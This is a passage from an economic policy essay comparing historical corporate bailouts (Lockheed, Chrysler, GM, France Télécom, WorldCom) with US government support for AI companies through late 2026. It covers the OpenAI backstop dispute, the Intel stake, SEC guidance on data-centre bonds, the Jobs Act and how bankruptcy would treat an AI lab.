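| Chrysler, 1979 | Jobs at the company and its suppliers | Guarantee of up to $1.5 billion in loans, with at least $1.43 billion of help from others | None; $311.1 million earned on warrants |
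| GM and Chrysler, 2009 | Jobs and suppliers during a financial crisis | About $60 billion in loans and share purchases, with both companies going through bankruptcy | Roughly $12 billion |
| France Télécom, 2002 | The company could not easily replace its loans, and the state was its main owner | Offer of a €9 billion credit line, then €9 billion of new shares | None on the credit line, which the company never used |
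| WorldCom, 2002 | Rescue refused, as service could continue in bankruptcy | Private loans during bankruptcy | No rescue money |
| Global Crossing, 2002 | Rescue refused, as service could continue in bankruptcy | Sale to a foreign buyer | No rescue money |

Lockheed, the largest American defence contractor, ran short of cash partly because Rolls-Royce had gone bankrupt while developing the engines for Lockheed's new TriStar airliner. The British government would pay to finish the engines only if the US government made sure that Lockheed survived to buy them. The Senate approved a loan guarantee for Lockheed by a single vote.

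Chrysler's rescue in 1979 resembled an American bankruptcy reorganisation, in which a court protects a company from its creditors while they negotiate who gives up what. Chrysler's banks, workers, suppliers and dealers, and the states and cities where it operated, all had to contribute. The law on the rescue set out most of these contributions in advance and added government-backed credit.

In 2009, the government combined a bailout with bankruptcy to rescue General Motors and Chrysler. Congress had failed to agree on help for the carmakers, so the Bush administration lent them money from TARP. The Obama administration then took both through bankruptcy, where new companies bought the useful assets and left most of the old debts behind. GM's shareholders lost almost everything, and the government received about 61% of the new GM.

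France Télécom owed nearly €70 billion, much of it from buying other telecom companies at the top of the boom. The French state owned more than half of its shares. In July 2002, the finance minister, Francis Mer, said in a newspaper interview that the state would do what was necessary if the company had trouble raising money. A rating agency kept the company's debt out of the riskiest category, citing the state's support. By December, the state had offered a credit line, and private investors later joined it in buying new shares.

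The European Commission ruled in 2004 that the offer had been illegal state aid. European courts finally rejected that ruling in 2016. The dispute shows how hard it can be to tell a bailout from a sensible investment by an existing owner. The state's shares soon rose above the price it had paid for them, but without Mer's promise the company might have had to pay more to raise money, or might not have been able to raise it at all.

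### Testing four explanations

Larger companies seem more likely to be rescued, but size alone does not secure a rescue. In Faccio and colleagues' study, companies with a higher market value were more likely to receive help, after allowing for political connections and several differences between countries. WorldCom was not rescued, although it reported assets of more than $100 billion when it filed for bankruptcy. Even allowing for the fraud and overpriced acquisitions that had inflated that figure, it was much larger than Lockheed or Chrysler had been when the government rescued them.

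Supporters of the Lockheed, Chrysler and GM rescues all stressed jobs. Faccio and colleagues also found more rescues among firms with more workers, but large companies usually employ more people, and the study could not separate the effect of employment from that of company size. It also could not show whether governments were protecting the economy or trying to win votes.

The US government did not mount a rescue during the telecom bust despite the heavy job losses, so large job losses are not enough either. The case for a rescue depends more on how many jobs it would save compared with bankruptcy. If 80 of a company's 100 employees would keep their jobs after bankruptcy and 90 would after a rescue, the rescue saves 10 jobs. Most of the telecom jobs had depended on a construction boom that was already over, and paying WorldCom's lenders would not have brought it back.

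In the car industry, one company's collapse could have stopped production at others. Ford did not need emergency loans in 2008, but its chief executive supported help for GM and Chrysler because all three bought parts from many of the same suppliers. If those suppliers had failed, Ford's factories would have stopped too. Carmaking jobs were also concentrated in a few states, whose representatives had strong reasons to protect them.

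A government may need a company's defence products without needing the company itself. Britain let Rolls-Royce fail but bought its aircraft-engine business. Chrysler was building tanks for the American army when it asked for help in 1979, but in 1982 it sold that business to General Dynamics, which kept making the tanks. The loans guaranteed for Lockheed were for a civilian airliner, not weapons.

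Global Crossing's cables carried traffic that mattered to national security. Hutchison Whampoa, a Hong Kong company, dropped its bid for a stake after American officials raised security concerns. The officials approved the purchase by Singapore Technologies Telemedia on conditions that protected the network. This suggests that an asset's defence value gives governments a strong reason to control who owns it, but a weaker reason to save its previous owners.

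**Whether service can continue** best explains the contrast between the telecom and car companies. WorldCom's customers could keep making calls while its creditors argued, and a regulator could delay any attempt to cut them off. Serving them cost less than they paid, so the network was worth running once the old debts were gone. Private lenders offered the company up to $2 billion to operate during its bankruptcy.

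GM was in a much worse position. Car buyers expect the maker to honour warranties and supply parts for years, so a bankrupt carmaker can lose customers quickly. In early 2009, banks were also too short of funds to lend GM the tens of billions of dollars it needed during bankruptcy. Without public money, it would probably have had to close its factories and sell them. The government lent GM the money and backed its warranties, which let a court reduce the company's debts without stopping production.

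The theory that governments step in when too many firms fail together also does not fully explain the telecom bust. Dozens of carriers failed within about two years, and few healthy rivals could afford to buy them, yet the federal government rescued none of the big networks. In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, assets lose value when outsiders have to run them. Fibre networks sold for very little, but most kept working under the same staff, so the low prices hurt creditors more than customers.

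France Télécom is an exception to this pattern. The state intervened even though the company's network, too, could probably have kept running through a reorganisation. The state stood to lose its own investment, and a default would have been embarrassing because people closely associated the company with the state. Faccio and colleagues found that a government's shareholding did not clearly make a rescue more likely, but that governments were more willing to rescue companies they had once privatised.

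The six cases suggest that officials are most likely to pay when bankruptcy would stop a service that other people depend on and no private lender or buyer can keep that service running. They cannot prove a general rule, especially because they are famous cases whose outcomes are already known. Political influence can also decide close cases, such as Lockheed's guarantee, which would have failed if one senator had voted differently.

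### Why a bank run is different

A bank's customers are also its creditors, so when it stops paying, they immediately lose the money they need for wages and rent. Chrysler's customers, by contrast, could still drive their cars when the company fell behind on its loans.

In an ordinary bankruptcy, a court can keep a manufacturer open by stopping creditors from collecting debts for a few months. A bank's depositors are its creditors, so the same order would freeze their accounts, which is the harm a rescue is meant to prevent. American law therefore keeps banks out of ordinary bankruptcy and gives regulators special powers to close or sell them.

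Banks can also collapse much faster. Chrysler negotiated its rescue over several months in 1979. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank, which served many technology start-ups, withdrew $42 billion in a single day, about a quarter of its deposits. Regulators closed it the next morning. Over the weekend, fearing runs on other banks, they promised to protect every depositor, including those with more than the insured $250,000, but not the bank's shareholders.

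Emergency loans can fully solve some bank runs. Suppose a bank owes depositors 100 and has made loans that will bring in 110 over five years, but could sell them today for only 85. If the central bank lends it enough to repay worried depositors, the bank can wait for the 110 and then repay the central bank. The same help would not save a data-centre company that owes 100 and whose buildings and chips will earn only 60. A loan would postpone its failure, but someone would still have to bear the loss of 40.

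In practice, officials have to judge within hours whether a bank's loans are worth 110, and they may be wrong. An industrial company can also be sound but short of cash, as some were in 2008 when credit markets froze. But if its debts are long-term, it has time to prove it is sound, while a false rumour can ruin a bank within days.

A government can protect the banking system without rescuing the company whose failure threatens it. Suppose the data-centre company owes all of its 100 of debt to one bank, which has 35 of capital to absorb losses. When the company fails, the bank loses 40 and is 5 short of what it owes depositors. The government can cover that shortfall for 5, whereas repaying the company's unpaid debt would cost 40 and would also spare the bank's shareholders their loss of 35.

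## Government support for AI companies since 2025

By early December 2026, the United States government had not rescued a failing AI company, since no large one had failed. It had loosened some rules for the industry, bought shares in a chip maker and pressed Nvidia to take back its chief executive, but it had refused to guarantee data-centre loans. People on both the left and the right have called some of these measures bailouts, though the measures differ considerably in who gains and what the public could lose.

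### The backstop dispute of November 2025

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that the company hoped banks, investment firms and perhaps governments would help finance its data centres. She spoke of a federal "backstop", a guarantee that would make loans cheaper and let OpenAI borrow a larger share of the cost.

Suppose a data centre costs 100. Without a government guarantee, lenders might lend 60 at 9% interest, or 5.4 a year, and the company puts up the other 40. If the government guarantees the debt, they might lend 90 at 5%, or 4.5 a year. The company then needs only 10 for each data centre, so its 40 can start four instead of one. If each turns out to be worth only 60, lenders without a guarantee still get their money back, but with the guarantee taxpayers lose 30 on each of the four.

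Friar withdrew the remark the same day, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point". On November 6, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He added that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions.

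Altman also had to explain an earlier interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, in which he had said that the government would end up as the "insurer of last resort" for AI. He said they had been discussing catastrophes, such as a huge cyberattack carried out with AI, not losses on data centres. Cowen's question supports this explanation, because it was about how governments insure nuclear power. But Altman's answer also mentioned how governments step in during financial crises, which gave critics some basis for linking his remark to financial bailouts.

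Altman did accept one kind of federal guarantee, for loans to chip factories in the United States. He wrote that OpenAI had discussed such guarantees but had not formally applied for one. He argued that the factories would serve every American company, whereas a guarantee for OpenAI's data centres would serve OpenAI. The difference is real, though OpenAI would also gain from a larger supply of chips.

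OpenAI had nevertheless asked for public money for data centres nine days before Friar spoke. In a letter to the White House dated October 27, it proposed expanding a tax credit that Congress had created for chip factories to include AI data centres. The credit covers 35% of a qualifying investment. If all of the $8.2 billion campus in Van Nieuwerburgh's example qualified, the credit would be worth about $2.9 billion.

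A tax credit can cost the public much more than a guarantee. If each data centre in the earlier example has a 10% chance of failing and costing taxpayers 30, the guarantee costs an average of 3 per data centre. A 35% credit costs 35 whether the project succeeds or fails. The guarantee is more dangerous in one respect, because many of the failures would happen at the same time in a bust.

The government quickly refused a guarantee. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote that there would be no federal bailout because the country had at least five major developers of advanced models and others would replace any that failed, as Albergotti reported in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout* (2025). Sacks added that the administration did want to make it easier to get permits and generate power. A day later, unnamed officials said that a backstop was not under consideration, according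 to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

These refusals are weak evidence of what the government would do in a crisis. Refusing cheaper loans to a growing company is easy, and the officials did not have to weigh the damage from a collapse.

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wanted firmer assurances. In a November 18 letter to Sacks and the White House science adviser, she suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the economy so that the government would have to step in (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She asked what help the administration was planning, whether officials had met AI companies to discuss it, and how taxpayers would share in any gains. She objected to leaving taxpayers with the risk while executives and investors took the profits, but not to tax credits and loan guarantees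 themselves.

Warren also wrote that OpenAI wanted loan guarantees or grants that could prop up its data centres, under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplies for national security. OpenAI's request was narrower. It proposed loans and guarantees for manufacturers, partly to speed up deliveries of grid equipment such as transformers. This would have helped data centres get power without covering OpenAI's own debts. Warren's evidence of a deliberate strategy is thin, because a company that only wanted to grow fast would sign many of the same deals. Lenders may treat an entangled company as safer whether or not it became entangled on purpose.

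### When public help becomes a bailout

Block counts tax relief and looser rules as covert bailouts, which helps identify costs that appear in no budget. But if every favour to an industry counted, most economic policy would be a covert bailout. A law that saves builders money by shortening the wait for permits is ordinary industrial policy if the builders are financially sound, but a covert bailout if officials wrote it to save a builder that was about to default.

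The table therefore sorts the main measures by whether the firm was in trouble, whether the help was meant for that firm or for anyone who qualified, and whether taxpayers took on a risk that private lenders had refused.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Is it a bailout? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal guarantee for data-centre debt | OpenAI's finance chief raised the idea and withdrew it; officials refused | It would have committed taxpayers to one in advance |
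| Tax credit for data centres | OpenAI asked for it in October 2025 | No; it would be a subsidy for anyone who builds |
| Stake in Intel | The government agreed to buy about 10% in August 2025 | Only in part, since Intel was struggling but could still raise private money |
| Stakes in AI companies | Trump was considering them in autumn 2026 | That depends on the price and on the company's condition |
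| Public contracts | Agencies buy services from several AI labs | No, unless they overpay |
| Guidance on data-centre bonds | Securities regulators' staff issued it in July 2026 | No; it loosened rules, but not to save a failing firm |
| Jobs Act | Trump signed it on December 3, 2026 | No; it is industrial policy that helps many industries |
| Return of Nvidia's chief executive | Nvidia's board agreed after pressure from Trump | No; Nvidia received no public money |

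### Public shares and public contracts

Intel, which designs and manufactures processors, lost almost $19 billion in 2024 and was struggling to find outside customers for its factories. In August 2025, the government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for about 10% of the company. Congress had already set the money aside to support chip manufacturing, and Intel had expected to receive most of it as grants.

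The government bought its Intel shares at a discount, paying $20.47 each when the market price was $24.80. The Japanese investment company SoftBank had agreed to pay $23 a share earlier the same week. General Motors had no such private investors in 2009. However, the government also dropped some of the conditions on its earlier grants to Intel, which reduced its influence over whether Intel would build the factories.

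Kyrylenko (2026) reports in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* that by the autumn of 2026, Trump was also considering government stakes in AI companies. Whether such a stake was a bailout would depend largely on the price the government paid. Suppose a lab's shares are worth 100 and it needs 20 in cash. An investor who puts in 20 should get a sixth of the company, which is then worth 120. If the government puts in 20 but accepts only a tenth, its shares are worth 12, and it has given 8 to the other owners. If the company instead gives the government shares in return for permits or contracts, the other owners may lose.

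Any such stake would make the government part-owner of a company it regulates. Officials might hesitate to impose a rule that lowered the value of the public's shares, or to let the company fail. The evidence from past rescues is mixed on whether public ownership makes a rescue more likely.

Public contracts have so far been too small to keep an AI lab in business. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The full $200 million would be about a quarter of one percent of Anthropic's current yearly revenue. Several labs also offered their chatbots to government agencies for a dollar or less, presumably hoping for larger orders later.

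Contracts could become a hidden subsidy if the government overpaid for computing capacity or reserved capacity it did not need. The government can also end contracts abruptly. In February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its limits on some military uses.

### The guidance on data-centre bonds

After the 2008 crisis, Congress required companies that sell most kinds of asset-backed securities to keep at least 5% of the credit risk, to give them a reason to check their borrowers.

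Owners of data centres began selling bonds of this kind in 2018. They followed the rules as a precaution, because nobody was sure that the rules applied. On July 29, 2026, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, agreed with the law firm Latham & Watkins that they do not. The reasoning, as the firm explains it in *Latham Letter Delivers Regulatory Clarity for Data Center Securitizations* (2026), has three steps:

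1. The rules cover securities backed by a "self-liquidating" financial asset, such as a loan or a lease, if the payments to investors come mainly from that asset.
2. Since 1992, the SEC has taken "self-liquidating" to mean that the asset turns into cash by its own terms within a limited time. A five-year car loan does this, because the lender has nothing left to collect after the last payment.
3. A data centre does not. When its leases end, the building is still there, and the owner has to find new tenants or sell it.

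This follows the wording of the definition, but the result is odd. Most of the bondholders' money comes from tenants' rent, and a lease ends on a fixed date. As Trapanick and Carpenter (2026) point out in *SEC Exempts Data-Center Bonds From Key Securitization Rules*, bonds backed by a mortgage on a data centre must still follow the rules, even though the same rent could repay them.

The guidance also exempts these deals from a ban on certain conflicts of interest and from some disclosure requirements. For example, issuers no longer have to publish outside reviewers' findings at least five business days before the first sale. Because the guidance is a staff letter, the SEC could reverse it more easily than a formal rule change.

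The main worry is that owners who can pass on all of the risk will build and sell weaker projects. Latham & Watkins replies that owners typically keep a stake of 30% or more. Kevin Fingeret, a partner at the firm, told Trapanick and Carpenter that the bonds could not get strong credit ratings otherwise. If the bonds equal 70% of a data centre's value, that value can fall by 30% before bondholders lose anything, so a 5% minimum makes no difference to owners who already keep this much.

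That is a good answer for a typical deal in 2026, but a legal minimum exists mainly for atypical deals. Lenders may accept a smaller owner's stake as a boom goes on, as Minsky would expect. Debt already covers about 90% of the cost of Meta's Hyperion campus, though its bondholders also have Meta's guarantee. An owner who keeps 30% by choice can also sell that stake soon after, whereas the retention rules generally forbid selling or hedging the required 5% for at least two years. Latham & Watkins also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it has advised on nearly all of these securitisations.

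The market is still fairly small. Sales of these securities grew from $2.4 billion in 2020 to $15.5 billion in 2025, about a seventh of what the hyperscalers raised from bonds that year. Taxpayers have guaranteed none of it. The guidance could cost them money only indirectly, if it led to weaker deals and the losses from those deals reached a bank or insurer that the government felt it had to save.

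### The Jobs Act

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act affects far more projects. Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced it in September 2026. The Senate passed it 62–33 on November 19, and the House passed it 249–176 on December 1. Trump signed it two days later (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). The bill had deeply divided Democrats, according to *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (Geman, 2026).

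Most of the Act is about permission to build. Federal agencies must review the environmental effects of projects such as power lines, and opponents often sue over those reviews. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) explains that the Act cuts the deadline for suing from six years to 150 days and allows only people who commented on a project to sue. A court that finds a mistake can send the review back for correction but can no longer cancel the approval and stop construction. The sponsors also wanted developers to keep their permits except in extraordinary circumstances, after a violation of law, or under a court order, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Heinrich, Lee, Capito, and Whitehouse Introduce Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026).

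These changes help solar farms and gas pipelines as much as data centres. AI companies benefit mainly because they are short of electricity. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, calls the Act "very much a data center bill" for that reason, though its text is not mainly about data centres.

The Act also requires federal regulators to charge large data centres for the grid upgrades they need. One sponsor's office, drawing on a consultancy's report, estimated that data centres could pay about $55 billion towards transmission lines over ten years, $35 billion more than under existing policy (Edwards 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The extra $35 billion averages $3.5 billion a year, about half a percent of what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026.

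Getting power sooner could easily be worth more than the extra $35 billion. The buildings and power connections of Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus cost $2.6 billion. At 8% interest, leaving them idle for a year costs about $210 million, even before the owner buys any chips. At that rate, the industry would recover the $35 billion if the Act let about 34 gigawatts of data centres open a year earlier. Fewer gigawatts would probably be enough, because a data centre without power also earns no profit.

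Critics on the left think the Act is the start of a rescue. Sarah Bloom Raskin, a former deputy Treasury secretary, and Kristina Karlsson call it a "regulatory AI bailout" in *The AI Bailout begins with BAAJA* (2026). They compare it to two laws of 1980 and 1982 that lifted restrictions on struggling savings and loan associations, which led them to take more risks before they collapsed. They also expect the grid charges to push data centres to build their own gas plants.

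The comparison is weak because those associations were already failing and the government had insured their deposits. The Jobs Act does not insure loans to AI companies, and a company that gets its permits faster can still go bankrupt. The critics would have a stronger argument if they focused on overbuilding. If companies are racing to build more than their customers need, faster permits let them build even more before lenders notice.

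Other opponents avoided the word "bailout". Cha and Kircher (2026), in *BAAJA Data Center Provisions Have Few Affordability Benefits*, told congressional staff that the Act would speed up data centre development against voters' wishes and do little or nothing for affordability. Edwards reported that Allie Rosenbluth of the campaign group Oil Change International called the Act "a massive giveaway to the data center industry". "Giveaway" is more accurate than "bailout", because a government can be too generous to an industry that doesn't need rescuing.

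### Nvidia's chief executive and the Pentagon

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026, over an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. He soon offered to return, but the board said it had no plans to take him back. Trump then publicly called for his return, saying it would be best for the company and the country (Orton, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, 2026). The board voted unanimously to reinstate him on November 23.

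Trump said afterwards, "I believe my intervention was very important," according to *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026). He also said his administration had assured Nvidia that Huang's return raised no national-security concerns.

Three days later, The Washington Post reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy had considered using the Defense Production Act to pressure the board. The Act does not let a president choose a company's executives, but an official told The Washington Post that the government could use it to make Nvidia shift production to less profitable military work (The Jerusalem Post, *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*). The Pentagon said the discussions "never happened" (Cook, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*, 2026). Trump's pressure on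 the board was public, but the threat to use the Act is uncertain because The Washington Post relied on three unnamed sources.

Threatening to cut Nvidia's profits is close to the opposite of a bailout, but the episode shows how closely the government watches the company. *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (CBS News) reports that officials gave economic reasons for wanting Huang back, and Cook describes worries about the technology race with China. Nvidia's shares rose 33% at the opening bell on the day of the vote, according to *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after Trump pressed board* (Inquisitr, 2026). A president who cares about share prices therefore has a reason to intervene. But caring who runs Nvidia is very different from paying its debts, and the company was making a profit of $65 billion a quarter.

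### Whether AI firms are too big to fail

People who think AI companies are becoming too big to fail point first to the stock market's heavy dependence on a few of them. Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, adds that OpenAI's many contracts give other companies and some foreign governments a reason to lobby for its survival. They also cite defence and the rivalry with China. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, whom Albergotti quotes, argued that if politicians really believe the race with China is existential, that belief naturally leads to public funding.

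Leicht doubts that OpenAI mainly wants an actual bailout. The company gains from the impression that the government would bail it out, because this makes nervous investors more willing to fund it and politicians more reluctant to withdraw their support.

The opposing argument is that customers need AI but not any particular company. Albergotti writes that technology companies are really groups of talented people, who move to other firms when theirs fails. In November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly fired Altman, almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Leicht points out that other companies could also use a failed lab's data centres. The Pentagon has made itself less dependent on any one lab by signing agreements with four.

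Which argument is right depends on why the company fails. Suppose customers need 100 units of computing capacity, and one lab rents 40 of them. If it fails because a rival has a better model, its customers switch, and the rival needs the 40 units to serve them. Some shareholders lose their money, but the data centres find a new tenant. If it fails because customers have cut their use of AI from 100 units to 60, nobody needs the 40 units, and the other labs are probably in trouble too. Sacks's answer works well in the first case but badly in the second. Leicht similarly finds it hard to see how OpenAI could fail while the rest of the industry survived.

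How easily others could take over also varies by type of firm.

| Type of firm | What others would lose if it stopped working | Who could take over |
|---|---|---|
| AI lab | Access to its models | Rival labs, quickly for most customers |
| Specialist compute provider | The capacity its tenants rent | Its lenders, or a hyperscaler with spare cash |
| Hyperscaler | Cloud services that many businesses and public agencies run on | Few companies, and slowly |
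| Nvidia | New chips, and support for those in use | Other chip designers in part, over several years |

The firms most likely to run out of money are mostly easier to replace than the richest ones. Oracle is the main exception, because many organisations depend on its services and it spends far more than it takes in. But customers pay for those services, so Oracle could probably keep the services running during a bankruptcy, as WorldCom did with its telephone network.

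Leicht also gives political reasons to doubt a rescue. OpenAI employs few people compared with the carmakers in 2009, and most of its staff work in California, which is not a swing state. A government could justify a rescue by AI's strategic value, as it did with Lockheed's, but a crash would make many people doubt that value. AI is also unpopular, he argues, and in the midterm elections of November 2026 voters did oppose data centres in most of the local ballots on them. Yet the Jobs Act passed within a month of those elections, with votes from 15 Democratic senators and 46 House Democrats. AI's unpopularity seems more likely to prevent direct payments to AI companies than help that voters do not notice.

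### What critics on the left and right fear

Conservative critics have objected as strongly as Warren and Raskin. Horowitz (2026), in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, argues that Washington is drifting back to "too big to fail", this time led by Republicans, and cites Huang's return as proof of how entangled the government and the industry have become. Kyrylenko objects that public ownership stakes would concentrate power in Washington. The left worries more about taxpayers' money going to rich owners, and the right about the state running private companies, but both would oppose many of the same measures.

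In an October 2026 essay for *The Atlantic*, Raskin warned that Trump could rescue favoured AI companies without asking Congress. The signs of trouble she listed included Oracle's claim in September that events beyond its control allowed it to delay a payment on a data centre, and OpenAI's sharp cut to its revenue forecasts in October. She argued that in a crash the president would control a bailout system with "essentially limitless authority", because the Federal Reserve and the Treasury have claimed more power in each crisis since 2008.

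The law is stricter than Raskin suggests, at least on aid to a single company. Since 2010, the Federal Reserve has been able to make emergency loans only with the Treasury secretary's approval and through programmes open to a broad group of borrowers. It may not use these programmes to save one failing firm or to lend to an insolvent one. A loan to OpenAI alone would therefore probably need new legislation or money that Congress had already approved for something else.

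A programme for a whole market would be much easier. In 2020, the Federal Reserve announced pandemic programmes to buy companies' bonds, and bond prices recovered soon afterwards, before it had bought any. Those programmes mostly excluded companies that had low credit ratings before the crisis. If the Federal Reserve used the same rules in an AI bust, it could buy Meta's bonds but not CoreWeave's.

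## Ways to limit the losses and the need for rescue

The Federal Reserve's emergency programmes start only after lenders have begun to lose money. Officials can act earlier by making debts easier to see and limiting how much any one lender can lose, but these measures mostly affect future loans. Once firms are failing, a government can lend to whole markets, rely on the bankruptcy courts, or bail firms out and set conditions.

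### Making shared risks visible

Meta's guarantee to the owners of its Hyperion campus could cost it up to $28 billion. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that Meta describes the guarantee only in footnotes to its annual report and has recorded no liability for it. Investors can find that guarantee, but it is much harder for them to discover that a developer, a compute provider and a private-credit fund all depend on rent from the same AI lab. In his article for Chicago Booth, Hepp urges investors to demand the names of the customers behind each fund's loans.

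The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, wants the government to ban listed companies from using special purpose vehicles to keep data centres off their balance sheets, or at least to investigate the deals. A stricter accounting rule could have much the same effect.

Disclosure costs little, but it reveals contract terms to rivals, and its record is mixed. After Enron collapsed in 2001, American regulators made companies explain their off-balance-sheet arrangements. Citigroup still had to take $49 billion of assets from off-balance-sheet vehicles onto its books in December 2007. In 2009, by contrast, regulators published the likely losses of the 19 largest banks and told ten of them to raise $75 billion, most of which came from private investors. The government had promised to supply any capital that investors would not, so disclosure alone does not explain why the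 banks could raise the money.

### Limiting what one lender can lose

International rules limit a bank's exposure to any one borrower to 25% of its core capital. Banks must count several borrowers as one if the failure of one would probably bring down the others. If a bank with core capital of 100 lends 10 to each of six compute providers that all rent mainly to the same lab, each loan is within the limit, but together they come to 60. Regulators can enforce the rule properly only if they know who the providers' customers are. Most private-credit funds face no comparable limit.

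Regulators can also make banks build up reserves during a boom, as Spain did from 2000. Gabriel Jiménez and colleagues found in 2017 that an extra percentage point of reserves before the 2008 crisis let firms borrow about 9% more during it. The rule did much less to restrain the boom, because firms that one bank turned away usually borrowed from another.

Strict limits on banks can push lending elsewhere. In 2013, American regulators discouraged banks from lending to heavily indebted companies. Sooji Kim, Matthew Plosser and João Santos found that other lenders took over much of this lending and borrowed from banks to fund it.

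Sponsors could also keep part of the risk. In July 2026, SEC staff guidance freed most data-centre bonds from the rule requiring sponsors to keep 5%, but evidence from commercial mortgages supports the rule. Craig Furfine found in 2020 that lenders subject to it charged higher interest, lent less relative to a property's value, and required more income to cover the payments. Restoring the rule would cost most current owners little, since they already keep more than 5%.

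### Leaning against a bubble or cleaning up afterwards

Economists have argued for decades about whether central banks should raise interest rates to restrain a boom. In 2002, Alan Greenspan argued that the Federal Reserve could not be sure a bubble existed until it burst, and that a rate rise big enough to stop one would badly damage the economy. He preferred to limit the damage after a bubble burst. Claudio Borio and others at the BIS replied that unusually fast growth in both credit and asset prices was a useful warning. The 2008 crisis strengthened their case, because dealing with the aftermath was extremely expensive.

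Modest rate rises have often failed to stop a boom. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from 4.75% to 5.75% between June 1999 and February 2000, but the Nasdaq index still rose by more than 80% from the end of June 1999 to its peak in March 2000. Larger rises in 1928 and 1929 preceded the crash and a depression, although later policy mistakes caused much of the damage.

The case for leaning against a boom with higher interest rates depends on how much they reduce the risk of a crisis. Suppose a rate rise adds half a percentage point to unemployment for a year and lowers the chance of a crisis from 10% to 9%. If a crisis would add 5 points to unemployment for four years, the rate rise adds 0.5 point-years of unemployment and prevents an average of 0.2. Lars Svensson, a former deputy governor of Sweden's central bank, made a much more detailed calculation in 2017 and also found that leaning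 does more harm than good. François Gourio, Anil Kashyap and Jae Sim showed that it can be worthwhile if crises permanently reduce output.

Raising interest rates is an especially poor way to restrain a boom in chips, because chips do not last long. If Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft needed a return of 11% instead of 10%, the yearly revenue required to justify their 2026 spending would rise by only 3%, from about $280 billion to $288 billion. By contrast, a rise in mortgage rates from 6% to 7% increases the monthly payment on a new 30-year loan by 11%, so homebuyers would cut back long before the hyperscalers did. Higher rates would put more pressure on compute providers with large loans to refinance, but limits on lending could do that without hurting homebuyers.

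### Lending to markets in a crisis

A central bank can prevent fire sales without choosing which firms to save. In September 2022, British pension funds were selling government bonds to meet urgent demands for cash. The sales lowered bond prices, which led to more demands. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds in less than three weeks and later sold them at a profit. In 2025, it opened a permanent facility that lets pension funds and insurers borrow against government bonds when markets are under stress.

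An insurer with losses on AI loans could use a facility like this to raise cash without selling its other assets. The insurer may keep less cash in normal times if it expects this help, which is why central banks usually charge more than the ordinary market rate. The facility would not help much with the AI loans themselves. If the chips behind a loan of 100 might sell for between 20 and 70, a cautious central bank would lend no more than 20 against that loan. The AI borrowers would still have to negotiate with their creditors or go bankrupt.

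### How Chapter 11 would treat an AI lab

Chapter 11 of American bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating while it reduces its debts or finds a buyer. Suppose an AI lab takes in 50 a year but spends 75, leaving it 25 short. It spends 25 on computing for customers, 25 on training new models, 10 on staff and other costs, and 15 on capacity it has agreed to rent but does not need.

When the lab files for bankruptcy, creditors must stop collecting old debts, and the lab's managers normally stay in charge. Most suppliers cannot cancel a contract just because of the filing, so customers would probably notice little at first. But the court's protection usually covers only the lab. If Google or Broadcom had guaranteed the lab's obligations, lenders could demand payment from the guarantor immediately.

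A bankrupt AI lab must pay for whatever it uses after filing, so it needs new money. The court can encourage new lenders by letting them be repaid before older creditors. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* (Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI companies may struggle to borrow if it is unclear which assets they own and can pledge.

The lab can keep a lease or computing contract if it makes up the missed payments, or drop it and leave the other side with a claim for damages. The law caps a landlord's claim for future rent. If the rent is 10 a year and 15 years remain, the landlord can claim 22.5 instead of 150. If ordinary creditors recover 20 cents on the dollar, the landlord receives 4.5. A developer that had borrowed 80 against that lease would need a new tenant quickly.

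The capped claim helps the lab by moving the loss to its landlord. Dropping the unneeded capacity cuts the lab's shortfall from 25 to 10. The office-rental company WeWork did this in 2023–24, cutting its future rent by about half while keeping most of its offices open. Jeffrey Moerdler, a data-centre lawyer, told Bisnow that specialist compute providers were "WeWork 2.0", because they sign 15-year leases while their customers commit for at most three years.

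**Models and data.** A lab that trained its own model normally owns the *weights*, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* explains that the law mostly protects weights as trade secrets, so their value depends on keeping them secret. A struggling company may already have cut the security staff needed to do that.

Licences for training data or other companies' software are harder to keep. A bankrupt lab usually cannot transfer a non-exclusive copyright or patent licence to a buyer without the owner's consent. Some courts also stop the lab from using the licence if the owner objects. Courts in Delaware, where many large companies file, have followed this stricter rule. A start-up built on someone else's model could lose its whole product, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic would be in a stronger position because they own their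 models.

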